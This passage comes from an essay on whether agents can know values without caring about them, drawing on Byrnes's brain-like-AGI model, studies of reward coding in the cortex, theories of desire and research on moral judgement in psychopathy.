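He also doubts that value has to pass back through every intermediate moment. Someone who feels cold downstairs and goes up to fetch a sweater has the sweater in mind all the way up. When the sweater feels good, the brain can raise the value of the idea of the sweater in a single update, without first raising the value of each stair. This matters for abstract values because an idea can stay in mind through years of varied activity, as the idea of justice may for a campaigner.

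### Whether every motive comes from a drive

Byrnes claims that every human desire, including the wish for justice, comes from innate drives, but he doesn't mean there is a justice circuit. In his account, innate circuits supply social instincts, such as those behind sympathy, guilt and pride, and learning attaches these responses to particular ideas in ways that may be complicated. He also warns against thinking of the two subsystems as a noble self at war with an animal one.

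Byrnes gives the example of a hunger striker who feels that his desire for freedom is truly his own and that his desire for food is an intrusion. Byrnes argues that both desires come from innate drives. The desire for freedom has an advantage because people associate thoughts about themselves with thoughts about how others see them, which arouse social feelings such as pride. So the striker's plans about his own conduct tend to favour freedom.

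Byrnes has four arguments for tracing every motive to innate drives. One is that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere. If someone tells a friend that she ought to put pebbles in her ears, she will ask why, and no answer will move her unless it connects to something that already attracts or repels her. The same is true of an appeal to freedom. This shows that some motives must be basic, but a basic motive could still be learned. To conclude that it must be innate, Byrnes needs his earlier claim that the cortex starts with no preferences and can acquire them only through signals from the steering subsystem.

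The other three arguments appear together in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The first is that a program such as MuZero would never start to care about justice if its reward were always zero. This argument doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring motives, such as copying. Byrnes accepts that language models learn by imitation, but says that nothing in biology learns that way and that everyday human imitation is very different.

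Researchers have been as successful in finding circuits for parenting and sociability in the rodent hypothalamus as in finding those for aggression, so he expects kind motives in humans to have a similar origin. Marblestone's essay describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus involved in a state resembling loneliness that makes isolated mice seek company. These findings make an innate origin plausible for the desire to be with others, but a desire for justice is much further from anything researchers can test in mice.

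The philosophical argument relies on David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. According to Byrnes, a cortex without the steering subsystem could only build a model that predicts its sensory input, and that model would include no preferences about outcomes. But Hume's principle is about logical inference, while Byrnes needs a claim about what can motivate a person. McDowell, who thinks that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation is enough to motivate her, could accept the principle and still reject that claim.

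The case for tracing all motives to drives depends heavily on whether the cortex learns from scratch. If it does, the claim is hard to avoid. If evolution built some preferences into the cortex, some of what people care about could come from those preferences.

### Evidence from cell types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, use Byrnes's division to explain why some regions of the mouse brain have more types of cells than others. Since 2023, several teams have published atlases of the entire mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in individual cells, grouped the cells into types, and mapped where each type occurs. The atlases showed the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of repeated copies of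 the same types, with modest local differences. Many researchers had expected the cortex to have the most types, and Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, had once estimated that it might contain a thousand.

Chen and Macosko also compare how the number of cell types grows with the number of neurons. Types increase much more slowly than neurons in the learning regions, but faster than neurons in the steering regions. They argue that a learning region can gain capacity by adding more copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding weights. A steering region has to handle many unrelated problems, and each needs its own specialised cells. Copying existing circuits could explain how the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years without a new design.

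The variety of cells is good evidence that these deep regions contain much specialised, inherited machinery, but weaker evidence that this machinery is the source of all motivation. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, for which the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing. A brainstem full of such reflexes would need many types of cell even if it had no influence on what the animal wanted.

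The division also doesn't match the atlases perfectly. The thalamus is rich in cell types, yet Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to support learning in the cortex. The preprint's interpretation is not independent of Byrnes's, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help during the writing.

Some of the experiments they cite bear more directly on motivation. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering subsystem can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a craving for air. That supports the claim that particular cells there generate particular drives, at least for the body's basic needs.

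### Evolution's main contribution

Marblestone was developing a similar view before he came across Byrnes's work. In 2016, he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which are rules that score how well a learner is doing, and that these train different parts of the cortex. AI developers usually train a network with a simple rule, such as predicting the next word. In his conversation with Patel, Marblestone suggests that evolution put much of its complexity into the brain's rules, with different ones for different areas and stages of development. On this view, human learning is efficient partly because the brain inherits a curriculum.

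An animal rewarded only for surviving to have offspring would learn far too late. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that evolution instead supplied many intermediate rewards, for things like warmth, food, play and exploration. Innate attention to particular things can also help an animal learn concepts that evolution could not have built in directly. He cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a simple detector for one object making another move. The detector picks out the probable cause of the movement, usually a hand. Once the infant can recognise hands, she can learn where people are looking, because they tend to look towards hands.

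The songbird may be Byrnes's best example of a reward that depends on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note is closer to the memorised song than expected or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. So an inherited urge to copy a tutor can produce rewards that depend on a particular learned song. This is the kind of link between drive and concept that Byrnes needs, although a song is much less abstract than a concept like justice.

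Even with such findings, Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It is unclear where the thought assessors are or how particular social instincts work, and he thinks finding out would take large brain-mapping projects. His support isn't fully independent, since he now largely adopts Byrnes's framework, although his emphasis on reward functions came first.

### What the account predicts

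If Byrnes is right, changing an adult's drives should change what she cares about but leave her capacity to know intact. Suppose a disease weakened the circuits behind sympathy. She could still say what kindness requires, predict who would be hurt by a cruel remark and judge an unfamiliar case, because these abilities depend on what her cortex has learned. But hurting someone would gradually stop feeling bad. Byrnes says that people he calls high-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but are not motivated by either. *Psychopathy: moral knowledge with weak moral concern* examines this claim.

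What she cared about might take time to change. Her thought assessors learned their predictions under her old drives, so helping a friend would still seem attractive until experience corrected those predictions. In the cake example, if the bite stopped being rewarding and nothing good followed it, the next error would be 0 − 8 = −8, and the value of lifting the fork would fall only from 8 to 4. Other changes could be immediate. For example, nausea can make food unappealing without relearning.

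The prediction is less clear for someone born with unusual drives, because drives also affect what people learn. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the brainstem make newborns attend to faces and speech. A child without that drive might study people less and understand them less well. The sociopaths Byrnes describes were very interested in people, if only to manipulate them, so they had reason to learn what others value. A lifelong lack of sympathy could therefore reduce a person's knowledge of values or leave it intact, depending on whether she had other reasons to be interested in people.

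Damage to the learning subsystem could also produce indifference. If an injury destroyed the thought assessors that link the idea of another person's pain to an innate response, the patient might keep both the idea and the drive but lose the connection between them. She might still flinch at a scream but feel nothing when told that a neighbour had been hurt. So a patient who knows a value but doesn't care about it could have damage to either the drives or the thought assessors, and a questionnaire about right and wrong could not show which.

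Byrnes's account also suggests why caring without knowing is rare for abstract values. A newborn can be hungry without any concept of food, because innate circuits detect the body's need. But she can't want to get out of debt, because that goal needs both motivation from the innate subsystem and an idea of debt from the learning subsystem.

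## Whether the brain has a goal module

A woman who wants to get out of debt differs in some way from one who only knows what solvency is, and a goal module might explain the difference. But "goal module" could mean four things. The brain might have an innate source of reward, circuits that fix from birth which events count as good. It might have a value function learned from experience. It might hold a representation of the current goal, such as ringing the bank before five o'clock. Or it might contain an explicit ranking of outcomes that puts solvency above a new car and below a child's health.

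A brain could have one of these without the others. So Premise 1 of the argument from humans, that the brain has no clean goal module, may be true if "goal module" means a ranking and false if it means a source of reward.

### An innate source of reward

The hypothalamus and brainstem are the best candidates for an innate source of reward. If Byrnes's account in *Two subsystems* is right, the woman's goal depends on her hypothalamus, but nobody could learn about the debt by examining her hypothalamus.

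Part of this reward source changes every day, as hunger comes and goes, while knowledge stays the same. A person who has just eaten lunch knows as much about bread as she did an hour earlier, but no longer wants it. Over a lifetime, drives and knowledge are less independent, because drives affect what people learn.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists people who would probably reject such a sharp division between innate drives and a cortex that learns from scratch, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. They hold that evolution gave the mind many specialised mechanisms with built-in content. Cosmides's best-known evidence is a logic puzzle that most people fail when it concerns letters and numbers. Many more solve it when they have to catch someone who takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it, and she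 infers that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats.

If that mechanism is in the cortex, some knowledge about fairness may be innate, but that wouldn't show that concern for fairness is innate too. Spotting cheats is as useful to a con artist as to an honest shopkeeper. To undermine Byrnes's account of motivation, his opponents would need to show that evolution built preferences into the cortex as well as knowledge.

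Byrnes's appeal to the uniform structure of the cortex may not rule out every opposing view. Some researchers propose "evolutionary pretraining", in which the cortex resembles a neural network that evolution has already partly trained. Such a cortex could look uniform and still contain useful innate content in the strengths of its connections, so Byrnes has to rely more on his evidence from newborns to counter this view. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him that the cortex learns from scratch, and George Ellis and Mark Solms draw a boundary similar to his in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017).

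Another objection is that Byrnes has revived the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean invented and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. On this theory, the brain evolved in three layers. The "reptilian" brainstem and basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) came first, then a "limbic system" made up of the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, and finally the neocortex, the seat of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have rejected this history because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. MacLean's groupings also fit poorly with what the parts do and how they develop in the embryo.

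Byrnes agrees that the theory is "rubbish" and admits that his own resembles it. But he moves the striatum, amygdala and hippocampus into the learning subsystem and groups the hypothalamus with the brainstem. He also drops the idea of a new brain on top of an old one. In his version, the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learning system steered by simple innate circuits, and both have grown since. Even fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement, with smell signals going both to a structure that learns from scratch and to another that he takes to be innate. The learning system has grown more in some animals than in others. The forebrain region that contains the cortex and striatum makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees and 22 percent in frogs.

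These changes deal with the false evolutionary history, but they don't show that Byrnes has put the boundary in the right place. Showing that requires evidence about the parts themselves, such as the variety of cell types that Chen and Macosko describe.

### Learned value across the cortex

A learned value function would be easier to change separately if it occupied one part of the brain. Recordings from mice suggest that it doesn't. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) trained five mice to associate some odours with a certain reward, others with a reward half the time, and others with none. They recorded 5,332 neurons in regions that included the prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex. In about 14 percent of the neurons that responded to odours, the response was best explained by the chance of reward, regardless of which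 odour signalled it. These neurons were similarly common in every region, though slightly more so in the prefrontal cortex.

Even the visual cortex responds to rewards. In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 54 mice that earned water by licking when a picture changed. About a fifth of the 54,039 units (signals attributed to single neurons) responded reliably to the reward, and these units occurred in all six visual areas. They responded differently when the mice missed a change or saw the same pictures with no task and no water. Most of them fired less around the time of the reward.

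One explanation is that a central source of reward sends signals throughout the cortex to help it learn. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* (2022) fits this explanation. While mice were learning to tell sounds apart, rewards and punishments activated most cells of one inhibitory type across dozens of cortical regions. This would be compatible with Byrnes's view, since the source of reward could still be in one place.

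Another explanation is that choice is a distributed process. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles* (2018) describes an artificial network that makes economic choices with no separate stage for computing value. Each layer receives a rough version of value from the one before and makes it more abstract. If the cortex works this way, removing its value function would disturb much else.

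*Brain-AI convergence* (2026) suggests that some of these signals may not be motivational. An animal can learn to predict rewards just as it predicts other events, so a cell that becomes active before the water arrives may reflect knowledge that water is coming rather than desire for it. A reward signal in the cortex therefore does not necessarily motivate the animal. Similarly, if the historian of monasteries learned which feast days a monk most looked forward to, some cells in her brain would presumably register the difference between those days and others, although she has no wish to attend.

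Experiments with food test more directly whether value can change while knowledge stays the same. A monkey learns which of two objects goes with its favourite food and which goes with a less preferred one. Experimenters then feed it the favourite until it has had enough, and let it choose between the objects again. A healthy monkey usually switches to the other object, because it still knows which food goes with each object but now values the favourite less. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews studies of monkeys with damage to the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes just behind the eyes. These monkeys learn new pairings as well as healthy ones do, but they typically keep choosing the food they have just eaten their fill of.

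At least for food, then, knowing what an action will bring can be separated from adjusting how much the outcome is worth. But this doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex stores value separately from knowledge. On a rival theory that Barack describes, the region represents the structure of the situation, including which rule currently applies, and a food's worth is one part of that representation. A person's concern for justice also probably involves far more learning than a monkey's appetite for a particular food, so it may be harder to change without affecting what the person knows.

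### A common scale for outcomes

To rank all outcomes, a brain would need a single scale on which it could place an orange, an evening off and a friend's good opinion. Economists describe people as if they had such a scale, but usually don't say whether it exists in the brain. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, think it does. They think the brain values each option in a "common currency" and then picks the one with the highest value. They associate this process with the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

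Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not normally choose this way. They are concerned with the worth of a single outcome, such as an orange, rather than a value function's estimate of all future reward. A person can prefer an orange to an apple because apples turn brown, without assigning a number to either. To choose between an orange and a car, she only needs to know whether she is thirsty or needs to go somewhere. Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out values when they need to, but doubt that they usually do.

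Different ways of measuring what something is worth to a person give conflicting results, but they should agree if people consulted a stored scale. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them. Someone who follows a rule of thumb may consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking could represent.

Honeybees show that a group can choose well without ranking its options. The possible sites for a new hive differ in about twenty ways that matter, but a scout typically checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If she finds a site good enough, she advertises it to the swarm. Sites then compete for supporters, and those that gain some attract still more. Hayden and Niv suggest that brains may decide in a similar way.

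Hayden and Niv also question the recordings that seem to show a common scale. Tremblay and Schultz found in 1999 that some orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. On a common scale, the value of the reward would not depend on the alternative. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which no experiment had tried as far as they knew. If neurons encode value, their response to two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should match their response to one picture that promises 0.2 millilitres.

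A more recent experiment supports their doubts about this region. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave two monkeys a choice between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of delivery, with a separate bar on a screen for each feature. Both features influenced what the monkeys chose, but at any moment only about 10 percent of the 322 recorded neurons tracked both features of the chosen drink, and almost none tracked both features of the rejected one. Neurons more often tracked a single feature. When a monkey looked at the sweetness bar of one drink, the neurons' firing reflected how that sweetness compared with the other drink's. Perkins and Rich note better evidence that the ventromedial cortex compares whole options, so the common scale may exist there.

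Sripada (2026) defends the neuroeconomists in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in the ventromedial cortex and the lower part of the striatum rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes, and predicts how people will trade one kind of good for another. He asks how else a brain could keep track of so many trade-offs between dissimilar goods, and update them when one of the goods changes.

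The two sides disagree most clearly about learning. Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn directly what to do, without learning what each action is worth. If four actions bring one, two, three and three drops of juice, an animal that learns this way may end up always choosing the third, with no record that the fourth is just as good. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned which of two options was more rewarding and which of two others was less punishing. When they later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to take the less punishing one, although the other was clearly better. They seem to have learned which option to favour in each pair, not what each option would bring.

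Sripada replies that rewards still determine which tendencies get stronger. For this to work, rewards from different sources, such as food and safety, must already be on one scale. The animal uses this scale when it learns and need not consult it when it chooses. He makes a similar point about rules of thumb, citing evidence that people learn which rule to use from how well each has worked before, taking into account the time and effort it required.

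Sripada's reply makes a common scale plausible, but when an animal uses the scale only to learn, it has no ranking of outcomes that someone could edit. If the reward changed, its habits would stay the same until new experience altered them, as with the rat in the corridor. Sripada thinks people compare values on the spot in many other choices, and he accepts that evidence could refute his view for particular kinds of choice. On present evidence, people can rank outcomes when they have reason to, but no one has found a standing list in the brain that covers everything a person cares about.

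### Current goals and predictions

People do represent their current goals, and they can change them without forgetting anything. A card player who has been sorting by colour can start sorting by shape and still remember how to sort by colour. Barack cites studies in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys encoded which rule was in force. But the brain doesn't seem to keep such information only there, because monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones on a task that required them to keep track of their own strategy without any cue. A monkey presumably follows a sorting rule only because it leads to a treat. The current goal is often just a means to something the animal cares about, so the goal can change without changing what the animal cares about.

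Some theorists deny that goals are a different kind of mental state from beliefs. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. It can do this by revising a prediction to fit the world or by acting to make the prediction come true. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and pressing the lever makes the prediction come true. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, who defend the approach, write that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

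Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. For the prediction that a hand is holding a mug to move the hand, the brain has to give little weight to the evidence that the hand is still at the person's side, or it would correct the prediction instead. Yet people watch their hands as they reach, and adjust if something knocks them off course. They must therefore represent both where the hand is and where they want it to be. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) adds that people can believe one outcome is the most likely and want another, like a football fan who expects her team to lose.

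Yon and colleagues also mention people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. This urge is hard to explain by prediction alone.

Defenders of predictive processing reply that some predictions have priority over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these "first priors" and use them to explain why some predictions move people to act. Yon and colleagues note that the brain might instead make separate predictions about what it might do and about how the world is. They would welcome such a theory, but say it would bring back much of the distinction the approach was supposed to remove.

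Predictive processing can still describe the historian, who predicts that a devout monk will refuse beef but makes no such prediction about herself. So even on this theory, knowing a value does not amount to caring about it. But the theory needs to explain why some predictions resist correction by evidence and others do not. If the answer is that evolution fixed certain predictions, such as that the body will be fed, then those predictions play much the same role as Byrnes's innate drives.

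### The reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder took a different approach in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their reward theory, desiring something for its own sake means that the brain treats it as a reward, so that the person's ability to represent it helps to produce the signal that drives reward learning. Suppose a father and his neighbour both hear that the father's daughter has passed an exam. They understand the news equally well, but only the father's brain treats her success as a reward.

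Schroeder thinks desires usually also cause pleasure and action, but he doesn't define desire by either. A person may want a storm to miss a friend's ship, although she can do nothing about it. Someone with depression may still want things without feeling much pleasure or doing much to get them. On the reward theory, this person still has the desires, and only their usual effects are missing.

The learning signal can seem irrelevant to desire. If a mother's brain stopped learning from rewards this morning, but she still ran to help when her child fell, most people would say that she wants to help. Schroeder can reply that desire is like water, which people recognise by its appearance and taste although its nature is a matter of chemistry. He argues that if the reward system is what normally produces both motivation and pleasure, it is the best candidate for what desire is. This reply is more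 persuasive as a theory of human desire than as a claim about any possible creature, since another creature's motives might have a different basis.

On this theory, people could have goals without a goal module in the brain. The historian and the monk can represent the rule against beef in the same way but differ in whether that representation connects to the reward system. Byrnes gives a similar account of how cake becomes attractive, in which "thought assessors" link learned ideas to innate responses.

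### Which goal module matters for premise 1

Premise 1 is most plausible if "goal module" means an explicit ranking or a separate store of learned values. Researchers have not found a complete ranking, and value signals occur in many regions that also process other information. With this definition, the historian is the right example for the argument.

The brain probably has a goal module in the sense of an innate source of reward. This source contains no explicit goals, so premise 1 might be true if read literally, but that would be a weak defence. Critics could say that people know values they don't care about only because drives from elsewhere in the brain make some ideas motivating and not others. The human case would then support a narrower conclusion, that a learning system with a distinct source of reward can know values without caring about them. That would apply directly to the brain-like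 AI that worries Byrnes. It would apply to networks trained end to end only if something in them, or in their training, has the same role as the drives.

Premise 1 is easier to defend if Byrnes's opponents are right that evolution built preferences into the cortex along with knowledge, because the brain would then have no clean boundary between its learning system and its preferences. But people's indifference to some values might then depend on innate content in the cortex, which a network that starts with random weights doesn't have.

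The argument from humans is strongest if caring about a value means having a representation of it that is connected to whatever moves the system to act. Any system that can represent a value without this connection can then know about the value without caring about it. This version doesn't depend on a separate store of goals, and it allows for an innate source of reward. AI Optimists could still dispute premise 4, since on their view a trained network may contain nothing beyond its habits for a representation to connect to.

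## Psychopathy: moral knowledge with weak moral concern

People with psychopathy may deceive, exploit or injure others with little remorse, yet many can still explain why such conduct is wrong. They look like a stronger example for the argument from humans than the historian of monasteries, because they ignore the rules of the society they grew up in, while nobody expects her to keep the rule she ignores. But researchers disagree about how well psychopaths understand their society's rules, and some doubt that the diagnosis identifies a moral abnormality at all.

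### What the diagnosis measures

Doctors have described such people for almost two centuries. The British physician James Prichard wrote of "moral insanity" in the 1830s, and in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), Hervey Cleckley treated a lack of moral sense as a hallmark of psychopathy (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*). Psychologists now define psychopathy by a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt.

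The standard measure of psychopathy in prisoners is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the prisoner for 60 to 90 minutes, reads his file, and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) sorts 18 of the items into four groups. The interpersonal items are superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying and manipulation. The affective items are a lack of remorse, shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and a failure to accept responsibility. Five lifestyle items cover traits such as impulsiveness and living off other people, and five antisocial items cover a history of bad behaviour, from early conduct problems to committing many kinds of crime.

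Studies use different cutoff scores for psychopathy. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010), a study in the Netherlands, used 26. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012), a study in Wisconsin, used 30 and counted only men who scored 20 or less as non-psychopathic. A man who scored 27 would be a psychopath in the first study but would fall into an intermediate group in the second.

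The total score can also mislead, because it reflects a criminal history as well as a lack of concern for other people. The four affective items are worth only 8 of the 40 points, so a man could reach 30 even if his assessor had no doubts about his remorse or empathy. That would be rare, because men who score high on one group of items tend to score high on the others. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, warn that studies using the checklist may exaggerate moral deficits, because some of its items directly score immoral behaviour.

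A criminal record is a poor guide to moral concern. In the Dutch study, 35 percent of the 23 offenders without psychopathy had committed murder and 48 percent a sexual offence, compared with 29 and 36 percent of the 14 with psychopathy. So the evidence that psychopaths in particular don't care comes mainly from assessors' judgements of their remorse, empathy and honesty. Most of the experiments have tested psychopaths' moral knowledge.

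### Moral wrongs and breaches of convention

A common test of moral understanding is to ask people whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy explains that children as young as three can pass this test. They agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but say that pulling another child's hair would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call hair-pulling a moral transgression and talking in class a conventional one.

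*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that in 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to a small group of psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They had trouble telling the two kinds of transgression apart. Someone with this difficulty might say that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is as strictly forbidden as hitting the waiter.

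Blair attributed the failure to a lack of empathy. A person who feels for the child whose hair is being pulled can see a reason not to pull it that doesn't depend on what the teacher says. Without that feeling, a person would have to treat the rule against hair-pulling like any other school rule.

But this explanation seems to predict that a psychopath, if the victim's pain means nothing to him, would say that hair-pulling is fine when the teacher allows it. Blair's patients mostly made the opposite mistake, saying that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Perhaps they could not tell moral rules from conventional ones, or perhaps they condemned everything because they wanted to leave the secure hospital.

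Cima and colleagues raise two more doubts. Researchers had given the adults stories written for children, so nobody knew how they would do on stories written for adults. Young people with psychopathic tendencies also made the opposite error from the adults, judging most of the acts permissible, and it is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would make young people too lenient and adults too strict.

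Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the task, in which participants had to sort the acts into kinds and couldn't simply call them all wrong. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits explained some of the differences. Aharoni and his co-workers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

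Their result weakens Blair's, but passing the test does not require much understanding. Most adults have heard many times that hitting people is worse than dressing oddly. The person Levy describes, who has only noticed which acts others condemn most seriously, could sort familiar acts correctly. The task shows that psychopathic prisoners can recite the distinction and perhaps apply it to a new case, but it can't show that they understand why a victim's pain matters.

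### Dilemmas about sacrificing one person

A second line of research uses dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the participant can flip a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find pushing the man much less acceptable than flipping the switch, though the numbers are the same. Researchers call dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" and those like the switch "impersonal". They call a willingness to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their consequences.

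Many researchers expected psychopaths to be unusually willing to push one person to their death to save several others. If most people refuse because they recoil from hurting someone with their own hands, a person who doesn't recoil should count the lives and push.

Cima and colleagues tested this by giving 14 personal and seven impersonal dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 healthy men. All three groups accepted the impersonal sacrifices more often than the personal ones, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. However, after a standard laboratory stress test, cortisol levels rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that people don't need normal emotions to make normal moral judgements, and that psychopaths know right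 from wrong but "simply don't care".

The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because every dilemma ended with "Would you X?", which is about what a man would do rather than what he thinks is right. If psychopaths know the rules but have no inclination to keep them, they should have answered this question differently from everyone else, and they didn't. They may have guessed what a decent person would say. Their answers would then show some knowledge of other people's values, but only because they weren't reports of what the men themselves would do.

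A separate questionnaire in the same study came closer to testing knowledge. It asked, for example, how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The psychopaths scored 276 on average, compared with 290 for the other offenders and 286 for the healthy men, and these differences were not significant either. Cima and colleagues included the questionnaire as a check on lying, but a man who would lie about the trolley dilemmas could lie on the questionnaire just as easily.

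The sample was also very small. The psychopaths accepted the sacrifice more often than the healthy men on 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which it would benefit other people, and on four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. With 14 psychopaths, such differences could be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real difference. Comparing 14 people with 35 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which means the typical psychopath would have to accept more sacrifices than about four in five of the healthy men.

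### The combined results

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld looked for smaller differences by pooling 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas. Others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who cared more about people's reasons than their decisions. In his most famous case, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. On Kohlberg's theory, a person who says Heinz shouldn't steal because he might go to prison is reasoning at a lower stage than one who appeals to the value of human life.

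The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for the tests of moral reasoning, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are small. Psychopathy would account for less than 3 percent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1 percent of the variation in moral reasoning. The correlation for moral reasoning was not statistically significant on its own. The correlation for the dilemmas was significant, and is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between groups, which the Dutch study would probably have missed.

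The correlations behind these averages varied widely, from −.41 to .67 across samples, and chance explained only a small part of the spread. The average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, so the published literature may exaggerate the effect. Most participants in the dilemma studies were students or members of the public who had rated their own personalities in questionnaires. Only two of the dilemma studies used the PCL-R. Cima and colleagues found a correlation close to zero, while Koenigs and colleagues (2012), who tested prisoners, found one of .33.

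A small correlation among students might arise only because few of them are very psychopathic. In their own study of 191 students, Marshall and colleagues found that those with more selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes gave less weight to high-minded reasons in cases like Heinz's. Psychopathic traits were not consistently linked to the students' answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

A second analysis in the 2016 paper is more relevant to caring. It covers six studies that used a questionnaire about which considerations matter to people when they judge right and wrong, such as harm, fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to nearly all of them. The correlation was strongest for harm, at −.26, though not reliably stronger than for most of the others. Someone can know that harm matters to other people and still report that it matters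 less to her. So if psychopaths mainly lack concern, it makes sense that psychopathy is more closely related to this questionnaire than to tests of reasoning.

### Judging an act and choosing it

If psychopaths know what is right and don't care, they should judge acts as other people do but choose differently. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French university students ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can send them to a room where a single patient is sleeping. For each dilemma, the students said whether the proposed act, such as diverting the fumes, was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would, but no more likely to say it was acceptable.

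This is the pattern that the "don't care" account predicts, but the evidence is weak. The link with choice was only just significant, and Tassy and colleagues analysed the two questions separately, so the results don't directly show that psychopathic traits affect choice more than judgement. Tassy's team suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they worded the question differently, and says that Cima's team asked whether the act was moral. But Cima's team reports asking "Would you X?", so wording can't explain why that study found no difference.

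Hauser and colleagues looked for the same split in 60 male offenders from German prisons and forensic hospitals, whose PCL-R scores ranged from 4 to almost 38. The men rated how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it. Their total psychopathy scores predicted neither rating. The two ratings had a correlation of .89 in the basic version of the task, so men who found a sacrifice more acceptable generally rated themselves more likely to make it.

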